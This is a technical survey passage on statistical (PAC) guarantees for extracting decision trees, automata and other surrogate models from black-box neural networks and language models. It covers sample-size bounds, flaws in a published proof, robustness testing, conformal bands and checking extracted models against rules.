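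A bound for the whole class is most useful for comparing many models before choosing one. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, search for decision trees that trade fidelity against simplicity. They draw one sample large enough to estimate the fidelity of every tree in the class, so the search can compare trees without invalidating the estimates. One of their benchmarks has four features with three values each and three possible outputs. They allow at most five internal nodes (the points where a tree tests a feature), which gives about 50 billion possible trees. Estimating all of their fidelities to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 5,663 samples, compared with 738 for a single tree.

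For infinite classes, such as trees that can compare a number with any threshold, the *VC dimension* (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) replaces ln |H|. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "accept if x is at least t" can label one number either way, but they can't accept the smaller of two numbers and reject the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. The agnostic sample size is proportional to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε², but the constants in such theorems are usually too large or too vague for a numerical certificate. The class of all DFAs has infinite VC dimension, because DFAs can produce every labelling of any finite set of strings, so a guarantee of this kind needs a limit on the number of states.

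### Decision trees for four language models

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) applied a finite-class bound to the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words. Every sentence had a blank followed by "was born", a time period, a place and an occupation. Blum and colleagues had used this template in 2023 to extract logical rules. The models could have put any word in the blank, but "he" and "she" were the most likely, so the task was effectively a binary choice.

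The template has 5 periods, 9 places and 8 occupations, which makes 22 yes-or-no features and 360 possible sentences. Ozaki and colleagues set ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. Their algorithm, TREPAC, queries the language model on a random sample of sentences and grows a decision tree, at each step splitting on the feature that best separates "he" from "she". It stops when the tree misclassifies at most k of the sampled sentences or reaches a size limit.

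Since small trees rarely fit a sample perfectly, Ozaki and colleagues derived a bound that tolerates k errors:

m ≥ (1/ε) · ln( |H|(k + 1) / (δεᵏ) ) + k.

They took |H| to be n²² for trees with n internal nodes. For trees of 3, 6, 10 and 18 nodes and k = 0, 5, 10 and 15, the formula gave sample sizes of 132 to 479 sentences. They ran each combination ten times on each language model.

Occupation mattered most in the resulting trees, followed by birth period and place. Among the most frequent rules, "nurse → she" made up 50%, "industrialist → he" 18%, "footballer → he" 16%, "boxer → he" 12%, and "fashion designer → she" and "dancer → she" 2% each. These rules are consistent with the occupational gender bias that Blum and colleagues had found.

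The guarantee is too weak to support individual rules. An error bound of 20% allows a tree to be wrong about 72 of 360 sentences if all are equally likely, and each occupation appears in only 45. The tree could therefore be wrong about every sentence that mentions a nurse and still satisfy the guarantee.

Ozaki and colleagues provide better evidence with a check in an appendix. Because there are only 360 sentences, they could calculate the true disagreement rates exactly. The table gives the average rates for trees limited to 10 nodes, with k = 10 and a sample of 367.

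| Language model | Wrong in the sample of 367 | Wrong among all 360 sentences | True disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 8.8 | 15.9 | 4.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 5.0 | 9.8 | 2.7% |
| BERT-base | 6.6 | 16.2 | 4.5% |
| BERT-large | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.9% |

The trees were much closer to the language models than the guarantee required. They also made about twice as many errors on the full set as on their own samples, and more than six times as many for BERT-large. A bound based on training data has to correct for this difference.

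### Does the TREPAC guarantee hold?

Sampling was unnecessary here, because there are only 360 sentences and each could have been queried once. That would have given an exact answer for any distribution over the sentences, with no failure probability, and would have taken fewer queries than five of the sixteen sample sizes. Random draws contain repeats, so even 479 draws miss about 95 sentences on average if all are equally likely. At the speeds that Ozaki and colleagues report, querying all 360 takes between one and a half and eight and a half minutes, depending on the language model.

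Their bound might still be useful for larger problems, but it has two flaws, one of which concerns the number of trees. A tree with n internal nodes can have Cₙ shapes, where Cₙ is the n-th Catalan number. Each internal node uses one of 22 features and each of the n + 1 leaves is labelled "he" or "she", so there are Cₙ · 22ⁿ · 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible trees. For three internal nodes that is about 852,000, far below 3²² (about 31 billion). For 18 it is about 4 × 10³⁸, some 90 billion times larger than 18²².

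Many of these trees compute the same function. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing a feature again on the same path changes nothing. The bound only needs to count distinct functions, so 18²² could still be large enough, but Ozaki and colleagues don't prove that it is. With the direct count, an 18-node tree would need at least 409 sample sentences even with no errors, instead of the 329 they calculated.

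The other flaw is in the proof. A tree with a disagreement rate of ε makes at most k errors on the sample with probability

Σ C(m,j) · εʲ · (1 − ε)^(m−j), summed over j from 0 to k.

The last step of the proof replaces this sum with (k + 1) · εᵏ · e^(−ε(m−k)), which leaves out the binomial coefficients and makes the bound too optimistic. For m = 187 and j = 5, the missing coefficient is about 1.8 billion. Mayr and colleagues had dropped the factor dᵏ from a similar expression, but that only made their bound looser.

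The formula is loose enough elsewhere to offset some of the error. For three nodes, k = 5 and m = 187, multiplying the exact sum by 3²² gives a failure probability of at most 0.047, still below δ = 0.1. With k = 10 or 15, the bound from the exact calculation exceeds 0.1 for every tree size above three. The table shows the results for k = 15.

| Internal nodes | Sample size | Failure bound with n²² trees | Failure bound with trees counted directly |
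|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 282 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
| 6 | 358 | 0.35 | 0.000005 |
| 10 | 414 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 18 | 479 | above 1 | above 1 |

For trees of up to ten nodes, the guarantee holds for all four values of k despite the faulty proof, because n²² overstates the number of trees by enough to compensate. For trees of 18 nodes, neither the count nor the proof supports the guarantee.

The guarantee also applies only to trees that made at most k errors on the sample. Ozaki and colleagues note that all of their training error rates were below 20%, but the theorem requires far lower rates, such as at most 5 errors in 319 sentences. For all four language models, only trees with at least ten nodes made five or fewer errors, and only trees with 18 nodes made none. So none of the trees without training errors has a proven guarantee.

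Testing the tree on fresh random sentences avoids all of these problems. For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the tree must agree with the language model on 12 sentences, whatever the tree's size. A tree with a disagreement rate of 4.5% would pass this test only 58% of the time. A test of 25 sentences that allows two disagreements gives the same guarantee, and such a tree would pass it 90% of the time. Testing all sixteen trees for one language model on the same sentences takes 26 sentences, by the finite-class formula with |H| = 16.

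The advantage of using separate test examples grows with the size of the extracted model. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) extracts trees with about 1,800 internal nodes from neural controllers that use 50 input features. It fits them to 100,000 examples and measures fidelity on another 20,000. Even for one fixed tree shape, with a single threshold per feature and two possible actions, ln |H| would be about 8,300. If a tree matched all 100,000 training examples, the bound on its error would be about 8%. If it matched 20,000 independent test examples, the bound would be 0.015%. Examples from the same simulated episode are not independent, though, so a tester would have to sample across episodes to claim that figure.

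### When distilling is cheaper than learning

The finite-class bound uses the network only as a source of labelled examples. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies what a learner gains from having the network itself. In *PAC-distillation*, the algorithm receives random inputs from D and a complete description, including the weights, of a model from a source class, such as neural networks. For every source model and every D, it must return a model from a target class, such as decision trees, that meets the usual PAC guarantee.

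Extracting a model is never harder than ordinary PAC learning of the source class with models from the target class, because the algorithm can run the network to label the inputs and ignore everything else. It can be much easier, sometimes with membership queries alone. Suppose a network has d binary inputs but its output depends on only k of them. Researchers widely believe that finding those k from noisy examples takes on the order of dᵏ operations. With queries, an algorithm can recover the function exactly with probability 1 − δ, whatever the network's architecture, using no samples from D and a number of queries that grows as k log d + 2ᵏ log(1/δ).

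Extracting a decision tree remains NP-hard in general when the algorithm can only query the network. Boix-Adserà's polynomial-time algorithm also uses the network's internal activations, so it doesn't work on a black-box network. It relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which requires that for each partial path through the hidden tree, such as "x₁ is true and x₇ is false", some weighted sum of the activations equals 1 when the conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

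The algorithm builds up paths one condition at a time. At each step, it fits a linear function to the activations to check whether the network represents the path, and drops the path if it doesn't. Few wrong paths remain, because a network can't represent many different combinations of conditions with small weights. Dynamic programming then joins the remaining paths into the best tree. For uniformly random inputs, the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree. For other distributions, it also grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

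In the 2024 experiments, Boix-Adserà trained networks on random trees over 100 binary inputs. For five trees of depth five, the algorithm checked about 539,000 paths per tree, 0.02% of those possible. Four of the extracted trees matched the originals on every input, to two decimal places, and the fifth on 97%. When the algorithm kept only ten paths at each step, agreement fell to between 69% and 81%.

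Another theorem shows that, with no limit on computation, ln(1/δ)/ε random inputs are enough if the target class can approximate every source model to any desired accuracy. This is the same number as for a fresh test. With DFAs, for example, the learner can draw 300 strings from D, note the length of the longest, and build a DFA that agrees with the network on every string up to that length. If longer strings had a total probability above 1%, a sample of 300 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. This works even though the class of all DFAs has infinite VC dimension, because the learner looks up the network's answers instead of inferring them from the sample. But for the bracket alphabet, the learner needs more than 28²⁰ queries if the longest string has 20 symbols.

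The saving can disappear when no model in the target class matches the network exactly. The learner then has to know which errors matter most under D, and the network's weights don't contain that information. Boix-Adserà constructs classes for which finding a model within ε of the best takes a number of samples proportional to the number of possible inputs divided by ε². In some infinite cases, no finite number of samples is enough.

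Later work has also relied on access to the network's internal layers. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) trains a smaller network first to imitate a larger one's hidden layer and then its output. The task is to tell whether a few unknown positions in the input contain an odd number of ones. The larger network's first-layer weights are largest at those positions, so the smaller network needs fewer samples to find them than if it copied only the output.

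*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) extends PAC-distillation to graph neural networks, which repeatedly update each node of a graph from its neighbours. A small network of this kind can compute whether a short path connects two nodes, while an ordinary decision tree may need exponentially many branches for the same task. The paper's distillation algorithm is efficient only for graphs of a fixed size, a constant number of updates and shallow update rules. Le and Weber tested a simplified version on graphs with six nodes, using source networks that were 100% accurate for rules of depth two and three. The distilled models were about 90% accurate at depth three but only about 75% at depth two, even when the search checked every possible path. A distillation theorem can certify such models only if its assumptions hold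 for the particular network and the implementation follows the algorithm, whereas testing them on fresh examples requires neither condition.

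## Networks that output numbers or probabilities

The tests so far count disagreements, which works when the network outputs labels such as accept or reject. Many networks output numbers instead, such as a steering angle, a score for each class or a probability for the next word. A simpler model almost never reproduces such a number exactly, so its disagreement rate would be close to 100% however good it was. The tester therefore chooses a *margin* λ and counts a disagreement only if the two outputs differ by more than λ. The disagreement rate becomes

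d_λ(A) = Pr[ |N(x) − A(x)| > λ ], with x drawn from D.

If the network has several outputs, |N(x) − A(x)| is the largest difference among them. Once the tester has fixed A and the margin λ, the difference on each input either exceeds λ or doesn't, so the sample sizes for labels apply unchanged. For example, if the difference is at most λ = 0.1 on all of 300 fresh inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that it exceeds 0.1 on at most 1% of inputs.

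### Fitting a model and its margin together

*Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) finds the surrogate and λ in one calculation. Its tool, DeepPAC, examines how an image classifier behaves near a single image. The classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest-scoring class. It is *locally robust* around the image if changing each pixel by up to r never changes the class. DeepPAC approximates each competing class's score minus the original class's score. The class stays the same as long as all these score differences are negative.

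1. Draw K images uniformly from those within r of the original, and query the network's scores on each.
2. For each competing class, set up an affine function (a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixels) with unknown coefficients.
3. Use linear programming to find the coefficients that make the largest error on the sample as small as possible. This error is λ.
4. Find the highest value that each affine function takes within r of the image, by raising every pixel with a positive coefficient by r and lowering the others by r.
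5. Add λ to these values. If the results are all negative, DeepPAC declares the network robust around that image.

An affine function is a reasonable choice because most networks are nearly linear over a small region.

The sample has to be larger than for a fresh test, because the same inputs determine the coefficients. Li and colleagues take the sample size from *scenario optimisation*, a technique from control engineering that replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. If the optimisation problem is convex, its solution violates at most a share ε of all the constraints, with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

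K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + v),

where v is the number of unknowns. (The paper writes η for δ.) With m input numbers and n classes, v is (m + 1)(n − 1) + 1, which counts the coefficients for each competing class and λ itself. It has the same role as ln |H| in the bound for a finite class of models.

In the paper's small example, a network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two classes, so there are four unknowns. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 2,182 samples. Linear programming returns the function −22.405 + 2.800x₁ − 9.095x₂ and a margin of 9.821. The function's maximum is −10.510, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Adding the margin gives −0.689, so the network passes.

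Real images involve far more unknowns. For the MNIST handwritten digits, with 784 pixels and ten classes, v is 7,066 and the same ε and δ would require 1.4 million samples. Even with ε = 0.4, the linear program had over 630,000 constraints and ran out of memory at 10 GB. DeepPAC therefore estimates all the coefficients roughly from one sample, freezes the small ones and refits the largest on a second sample. The frozen coefficients no longer count as unknowns, so a second sample of 8,000 is enough to refit 32 coefficients for each class at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

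A last fresh sample sets the margin for all classes together. Here λ is the only unknown, and the formula gives 1,582 inputs, more than twice as many as necessary. The margin is the largest error on the fresh sample, so it is too small only if the sample missed the worst 1% of inputs. The probability of that is (1 − ε)^K, as in the zero-disagreement test, so 691 inputs are enough.

Li and colleagues tested DeepPAC in 2021 on twelve MNIST networks to find the largest radius at which each network was robust. They compared it with ERAN, which proves robustness and so gives a lower limit, and PGD, an attack whose successes give an upper limit. DeepPAC's estimates mostly lay between the two. PROVERO, a tool that tests random images for changed labels without fitting a model, often gave a radius above 100 on the 255-point pixel scale, well above the radii at which PGD had already found attacks.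 This doesn't contradict PGD's results, because PROVERO certifies only that at most 1% of nearby images change class, and attacks can find images far rarer than that.

DeepPAC's formal guarantee for the network is no stronger. Li and colleagues prove that if a network passes, it changes class on at most a share ε of nearby images. DeepPAC's verdicts are stricter because it also requires the affine function to stay below −λ at the corners of the region, where every pixel has changed by the full r. Random images almost never come close to such a corner. If all 784 coefficients are equal, the function's value at its highest corner is about 48 standard deviations above its average over random images. The margin therefore may not hold at the corners, and the evidence that it is roughly right there comes from the comparison with ERAN and PGD.

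The method also works on large networks. DeepPAC used 121,600 queries per image on two ImageNet classifiers with about 25 million parameters each, while PROVERO needed an average of 737,297 on another ImageNet network. In a test on Baidu's commercial image-recognition service, DeepPAC could not certify a photograph of a dandelion at a radius of 5. Li and colleagues then submitted the corner image at which the affine function was highest, and the service ranked "sky" above "dandelion".

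### Trading λ against ε and δ

For a finished surrogate, fewer inputs fall outside a wider margin λ. A tester can choose a number k before seeing a fresh sample, then set λ to the difference in that sample that has exactly k larger ones. The exact binomial bound for k disagreements gives ε, and it is valid even though λ comes from the sample, because the tester chose k beforehand. The table shows the options for 1,000 fresh inputs.

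| Margin λ | Differences above λ | ε at δ = 0.05 | ε at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 0 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 6th largest | 5 | 1.05% | 1.6% |
| 51st largest | 50 | 6.3% | 7.5% |

If the 51st largest difference is 0.02 and the largest is 0.5, the tester can certify a margin of 0.02 for 93.7% of inputs or a margin of 0.5 for 99.7%. The first claim is more useful unless occasional large errors are harmful, in which case the second is. As in the tests for labels, reducing δ weakens the guarantee comparatively little. The tester has to divide δ among the three rows to claim them all at once or to pick the best one after seeing the differences. Alternatively, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers every λ at once if the tester adds Hoeffding's margin, here 3.9 percentage points, to the observed share of differences above λ.

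How much λ grows as ε shrinks depends on how rare and how large the worst errors are. In Li and colleagues' tests on 15 image-network pairs, tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the estimated radius by at most one pixel level. The affine functions therefore probably had few large errors on random images. The tester should also compare λ with the spread of the network's outputs, because a surrogate that outputs the same number for every input meets any margin wide enough to cover that spread.

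### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses the same sorted differences to put an error band around the output of any surrogate, however someone built it. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, explain it for surrogates of engineering simulations, such as models of the air pressure on an aircraft. To build a 90% band for a surrogate of a network, the tester needs m *calibration inputs* that the surrogate was not fitted to:

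1. Calculate the difference |N(x) − A(x)| for each calibration input.
2. Sort the differences from smallest to largest and take the one at rank 0.9(m + 1), rounded up.
3. For any new input, report A(x) plus or minus this difference.

The *coverage* of the band is the share of inputs from D for which the network's output falls inside it. The standard guarantee is that coverage, averaged over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn, is between 90% and 90% + 1/(m + 1). But the tester has only one calibration set. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues calculate that around 46% of calibration sets with 100 inputs give a band with less than 90% coverage, and around 10% give one with less than 86%.

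For a particular set of test inputs, the guarantee is that the band's coverage is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the PAC guarantee with a margin, where the margin λ is half the width of the band. If the errors are continuous, the coverage follows a beta distribution that depends only on the number of inputs, m, and the rank of the error that sets the band's width, so the tester can calculate the rank needed. With 100 inputs, rank 91 gives at least 90% coverage on average, but guaranteeing 90% coverage with 95% confidence requires rank 96, which widens the band. With fewer than 29 inputs, even a band set by the largest error does not meet this guarantee.

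A tester who already has a standard 90% band can instead keep it and state a lower coverage. With 95% confidence, this is about 85% for 100 calibration inputs and 88% for 1,000. (Anyone who implements the method should note that the paper's equation for finding the rank has 1 − δ where δ belongs. The appendix formula for an existing band is correct.)

The tester can get more calibration data by querying the network, so the guarantee averaged over calibration sets and the guarantee for the set in hand are often nearly the same. The distinction matters if queries are expensive or if the tester wants separate bands for different kinds of input, each of which needs its own calibration set. The band can also vary in width from input to input. Given any rough estimate of the surrogate's error at each input, the tester applies the same steps to the amount by which the actual difference exceeds the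 estimate. The coverage guarantee holds even if the estimate is poor, but the band will then be wider than necessary.

### Bounds that hold for every input

In control engineering, a single large error may make a machine unstable, so a bound that excludes 1% of inputs may not be enough. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (Bemporad, 2026) looks for the largest error over the whole input region instead of sampling. The method fits a small network to some initial inputs while minimising its largest error. A global optimisation algorithm then searches for the input with the largest error, adds it to the training data and fits the network again. After many rounds, the method keeps the version with the smallest worst-case error. If the search found the true maximum, this error is a margin that holds everywhere in the region, with ε and δ both zero.

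In his example with the most input variables, Bemporad approximated a controller that takes four numbers. With 1,000 initial inputs and 1,000 found by the search, the worst-case error was 0.065. Ordinary training on 100,000 random inputs gave a worst-case error of 0.399, about six times as large, although the average squared error was only about twice as large. Minimising the largest error on those random inputs only reduced the worst-case error to 0.398, so most of the improvement came from searching for inputs with large errors.

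The search is the method's weak point. Bemporad proves that if both functions have a limited slope, the algorithm gets within any chosen tolerance of the maximum after enough steps. But the theorem does not give the number of steps, and queries alone can't confirm that a black-box network has a limited slope. In the controller example, each search could evaluate at most 2,000 inputs, equivalent to a grid with fewer than seven values for each of the four numbers. For an MNIST image, even two values per pixel would make 2⁷⁸⁴ grid points. Bemporad accepts that the method, unlike random testing, may be limited to small-scale problems.

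### Automata with next-symbol probabilities

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next symbol, including an end-of-string symbol. The counterpart of a DFA for such a network is a *probabilistic deterministic finite automaton* (PDFA). It moves between states as a DFA does, but each state also holds a probability for every next symbol and for stopping. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities along its path. One example is the one-state automaton in Marzouk and de la Higuera's undecidability proof. It gives a string of n a's the weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

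L\* groups prefixes by identical answers, but next-symbol probabilities from a network are rarely identical, so the learner needs a rule for which ones are close enough to group together. Earlier methods allowed a fixed tolerance, but the resulting groups can be inconsistent. With a tolerance of 0.05, a probability of 0.50 matches 0.54 and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 doesn't match 0.58.

*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) introduced QuaNT, an algorithm that divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and treats two distributions as the same if, for every symbol, both probabilities fall into the same interval. The resulting groups are always consistent, and two distributions in the same group differ by at most 1/κ on any symbol. However, the interval boundaries are arbitrary. With κ = 5, probabilities of 0.41 and 0.59 count as equal, while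 0.39 and 0.41 do not.

Because the groups are consistent, QuaNT can replace the table of L\* with a tree. Each branching point holds a suffix, and each leaf is a state. To classify a prefix, QuaNT appends the suffix, queries the network and follows the branch with the matching intervals. If no branch matches, it has found a new state. On random PDFAs with up to about 300 states, QuaNT was up to 60 times faster than a similar algorithm that used a table and a tolerance.

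Those targets were PDFAs, and the equivalence check compared the two automata exactly. For a neural network, the tester has to sample prefixes instead. Passing the test certifies that the two models' next-symbol probabilities differ by more than the margin for at most a fraction ε of prefixes.

### How small errors add up

A network and its surrogate can generate very different strings even if their next-symbol probabilities never differ by more than 0.01. Suppose the network produces the letter z with probability 0.01 at every step, and the surrogate is identical except that it never produces z and adds the 0.01 to another letter's probability. About 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of the network's 100-symbol strings contain at least one z. The surrogate gives these strings probability zero, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.63, and it rises to about 0.99 for strings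 of 500 symbols.

If the two models' next-symbol distributions are within total variation distance τ after every prefix, their distributions over strings of length T are within 1 − (1 − τ)ᵀ, which is at most Tτ. For τ = 0.01 and T = 100, the simpler bound Tτ equals 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

A bound on each symbol's probability is weaker still. With 20 symbols and an end marker, ten probabilities could each be 0.01 too high and ten 0.01 too low, which gives τ = 0.1. Over 100 symbols, even the sharper bound is then 0.99997. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.05 for these strings by adding up errors, the tester would need τ = 0.0005.

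These are worst cases. If the network generates 100 fair coin tosses and the surrogate generates 100 tosses with a 51% chance of heads, the total variation distance between their distributions is only about 0.08. But the surrogate's probability for a single string can still be far off. It makes 100 heads in a row about seven times as likely as the network does.

### Bounding the error on whole strings

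Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation with Error Bound Guarantees*, avoid adding up errors by bounding the error in each whole string's probability. They want |P(x) − π(x)| ≤ μ, where P(x) is the network's probability for the string x and π(x) is the PDFA's. Their learner stores the network's outputs in a tree with one state per prefix, then merges states to shrink the tree. It makes a merge only if every string in the tree keeps a probability within μ of the network's.

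The bound therefore holds for strings the learner has already stored. For other strings, the learner relies on an equivalence test that draws a length and then each symbol uniformly at random. Baumgartner and Verwer also prove that the bound holds for every string, but only if the network behaves exactly like some PDFA and the equivalence check is perfect.

They applied the method in 2024 to recurrent networks trained on network traffic (CTU-13), file-system logs (HDFS) and supercomputer logs (BGL). The table gives the largest error on the test data, with the number of states in brackets.

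| Data | μ = 10⁻³ | μ = 10⁻⁵ | μ = 10⁻⁷ | μ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ (14) | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ (121) | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ (1,493) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ (3,644) |
| HDFS | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ (1) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ (1) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ (14) | 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ (798) |
| BGL | 3.0 × 10⁻³ (16) | 3.0 × 10⁻³ (165) | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ (918) | 3.0 × 10⁻³ (3,500) |

The largest error exceeds μ in nine of the twelve cases. Uniformly random strings rarely resemble real logs, so the equivalence test probably missed errors that the test data revealed. In one BGL sequence, the same log entry occurs ten times in a row. The PDFA predicts it accurately for seven steps but then, because of a wrong merge, underestimates its probability by several orders of magnitude. The strictest BGL run also reached its limit of 3,500 states, after which the learner merges the remaining states even if this breaks the bound.

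A model can also meet the bound and still be a poor substitute for the network. The one-state HDFS model easily meets μ = 10⁻⁵. Baumgartner and Verwer used the models to detect anomalies by flagging sequences that contain an improbable step. The network ranked a random anomalous sequence above a random normal one 99% of the time. The one-state model did so only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

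This can happen because nearly all strings have tiny probabilities. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 1/μ strings can have a probability above μ. With 20 symbols there are about 10¹³ strings of length ten, and at most 10,000 of them can have a probability above 10⁻⁴. A one-state PDFA that treats all symbols alike, the probabilistic counterpart of the DFA that rejects everything, is therefore within 10⁻⁴ of the network on practically every random string of that length.

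The same problem affects *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, whose learner queries the network for the probabilities of whole strings. With μ = 10⁻⁴, the learner extracted PDFAs with 10 to 91 states from the ten networks in the second track of TAYSIR. The winners' models had 55 to 1,412 states and a lower mean squared error on all ten networks. The learner accepts a model after testing 10,000 random strings without finding a counterexample. By the rule of three, one such test limits the share of random strings with an error above μ to 0.03%, but almost any model would pass on long strings.

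### Low-rank language models

The total variation distance over whole strings is a more informative target because it limits the error on any set of strings, whatever their length. Liu and Moitra (2024) prove in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that an algorithm can efficiently extract a model within a small distance of the original when the original is a low-rank language model.

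Here, a language model is a distribution over strings of a fixed length T. Each position in the string has a table with a column for every possible prefix and a row for every possible continuation. Each cell holds the probability of the continuation given the prefix. The model has *rank* S if, in each table, every column is a weighted sum of the same S or fewer columns. Hidden Markov models, in which a Markov chain with S unseen states emits the symbols, have rank at most S.

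In each query, the learner submits a prefix and receives a random continuation from the network. With probability at least 1 − η, the learner produces a distribution within total variation distance η of the network's, so η serves as both ε and δ. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, T, 1/η and the alphabet size.

For each position, the algorithm stores a few representative prefixes, chosen so that any other prefix's distribution over continuations is a weighted sum of theirs, with weights between −1 and 1. To generate a string, it tracks the current weights and converts them after every symbol to weights on the next position's representatives. Each conversion introduces a small error, which can grow exponentially with the length of the string. Liu and Moitra prevent this by correcting the estimate at every step with a projection based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,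 a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Unlike a projection based on total variation, this one has a contraction property that keeps errors from compounding. But it requires solving an optimisation problem for every symbol, and the extracted model is much harder to read than an automaton.

The theorem assumes that the rank is exactly S, which is unrealistic for modern language models. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) assumes only that the logits, rather than the probabilities, have approximately low rank. A logit here is the logarithm of a next-symbol probability minus the average of these logarithms over all symbols. The learner queries the logits directly, as some commercial interfaces allow. The total variation distance between the learned model and the queried model is at most a polynomial in the approximation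 error, the rank, the length of the strings and the size of the alphabet.

Golowich and colleagues measured the approximation error on OLMo2-1b, an open language model, using 4,000 prefixes and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. For ranks d between 5 and 500, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1. Their theorem requires the error to fall as 1/d^C for a sufficiently large constant C. At the measured rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times higher, so the theorem gives no useful numerical guarantee for this model. A simplified version of the algorithm learned a rank-4,000 model from a small story-writing network, and the learned model generated readable but odd sentences.

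A tester who can obtain string probabilities from both models doesn't need an assumption about rank. The total variation distance equals the average of

max(0, 1 − π(x)/P(x))

over strings x drawn from the network itself. Every value lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. After freezing the surrogate, the tester draws 600 fresh strings, takes the average and adds 0.05 to get an upper bound on the distance with 95% confidence. The number of strings does not depend on their length, and the surrogate can be any model that gives string probabilities, including a PDFA. For the surrogate that never produces a z, the average would be close to 0.63, and for the slightly biased coin it would be close to 0.08.

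## Using the extracted model to check properties of the network

One reason to extract a DFA is that software can check it on every possible string. A *property* is a rule about which strings may be accepted. One rule for the cruise controller, for example, is that a sequence may contain a brake action only if the driver has accelerated since the previous brake action. A program called a *model checker* runs the DFA alongside an automaton for the rule and searches for a string that the DFA accepts and the rule forbids. If it finds none, the DFA obeys the rule on strings of any length. The tester wants to know whether the network obeys the rule too, but the PAC guarantee only partly extends the result to the network.

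### What carries over to the network

Let V(N) be the set of forbidden strings that the network accepts, and V(A) the set of forbidden strings that the extracted model accepts. Let B again be the set of inputs on which the network and the model disagree. With confidence 1 − δ, B has probability at most ε under D.

Suppose the model never violates the rule, so V(A) is empty. The model then rejects every string in V(N), although the network accepts it. Every such string is therefore in B, and

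D(V(N)) ≤ D(B) ≤ ε.

The network violates the rule on at most a fraction ε of inputs, with the same confidence 1 − δ. A tester can check a hundred rules on one model without dividing δ among them, because all the conclusions depend on the same bound, D(B) ≤ ε.

If the model accepts a forbidden string x, either the network also accepts x and the violation is real, or the network rejects x and the violation is a false alarm, with x in B. The false alarms therefore have a total probability of at most ε, but they may make up all of V(A). For example, a model might match a faultless network on every string except one, which it wrongly accepts. If D almost never produces that string, the model passes its random test, but the model checker still finds the string because its search does not depend on D.

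Mayr and colleagues proved both results in 2020. They described the results as limiting the probability that the model checker's verdict is wrong for the network, but ε limits a share of inputs. If the model violates the rule, the verdict that the network also violates it can be wrong, however small ε is.

V(N) and V(A) differ only on strings in B, so their probabilities differ by at most ε. If D is uniform over strings of a fixed length, a tester can calculate D(V(A)) exactly by counting the strings that lead to each pair of states. If ε is 1% and D(V(A)) is 4%, the network violates the rule on 3% to 5% of inputs, so real violations must exist. If D(V(A)) is below ε, all of the model's violations may be false alarms, and the tester has to run the network on some of them to find out.

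The cruise controller produced such false alarms. Mayr and colleagues extracted seven DFAs from this network in 2021. Five violated the braking rule, but the network rejected every forbidden string that the model checker returned. The researchers then drew two million random strings for each of the five DFAs and found no forbidden string that both the DFA and the network accepted. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that such strings make up at most 1.5 in a million draws for each DFA. Drawing strings from V(A) would have tested the alarms more directly, since most random strings probably lie outside it. The DFAs had also failed their last equivalence tests, so only the weaker relaxed bound applied to them.

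### Learning the violations directly

*On-the-fly checking*, which Mayr and colleagues introduced in the same 2020 paper, avoids false alarms by having L\* learn V(N) instead of the network's whole language. For each membership query, a program runs the network on the string and answers "accept" only if the network accepts the string and the rule forbids it. The rule can be anything a program can evaluate, including a grammar or a second network. A model checker is more limited, because no algorithm can decide, for every DFA and every context-free grammar, whether the grammar generates all the strings the DFA accepts.

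If the learned DFA accepts nothing and passes its test, it disagrees with the target exactly on V(N), so D(V(N)) ≤ ε with confidence 1 − δ. If the DFA accepts any string at all, the network certainly violates the rule. L\* creates an accepting state only for a string with a 1 in the λ column of its table, and it enters a 1 only after the network accepts a forbidden string. The table therefore contains at least one real violation. Other strings that the DFA accepts are generalisations and may be false alarms, so the tester should take examples of violations from the table.

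When violations are absent or very rare, this method is little more than random testing. L\* starts by checking the empty string and the single symbols. If none of them is a violation, the first candidate rejects everything, and the equivalence test just checks random strings for violations. Learning becomes useful once a violation is found, because the DFA then describes where others occur.

On the cruise controller, every run passed with an empty DFA. Checking up to 66,847 strings took half a second on average, while extracting a DFA from the network took more than a minute.

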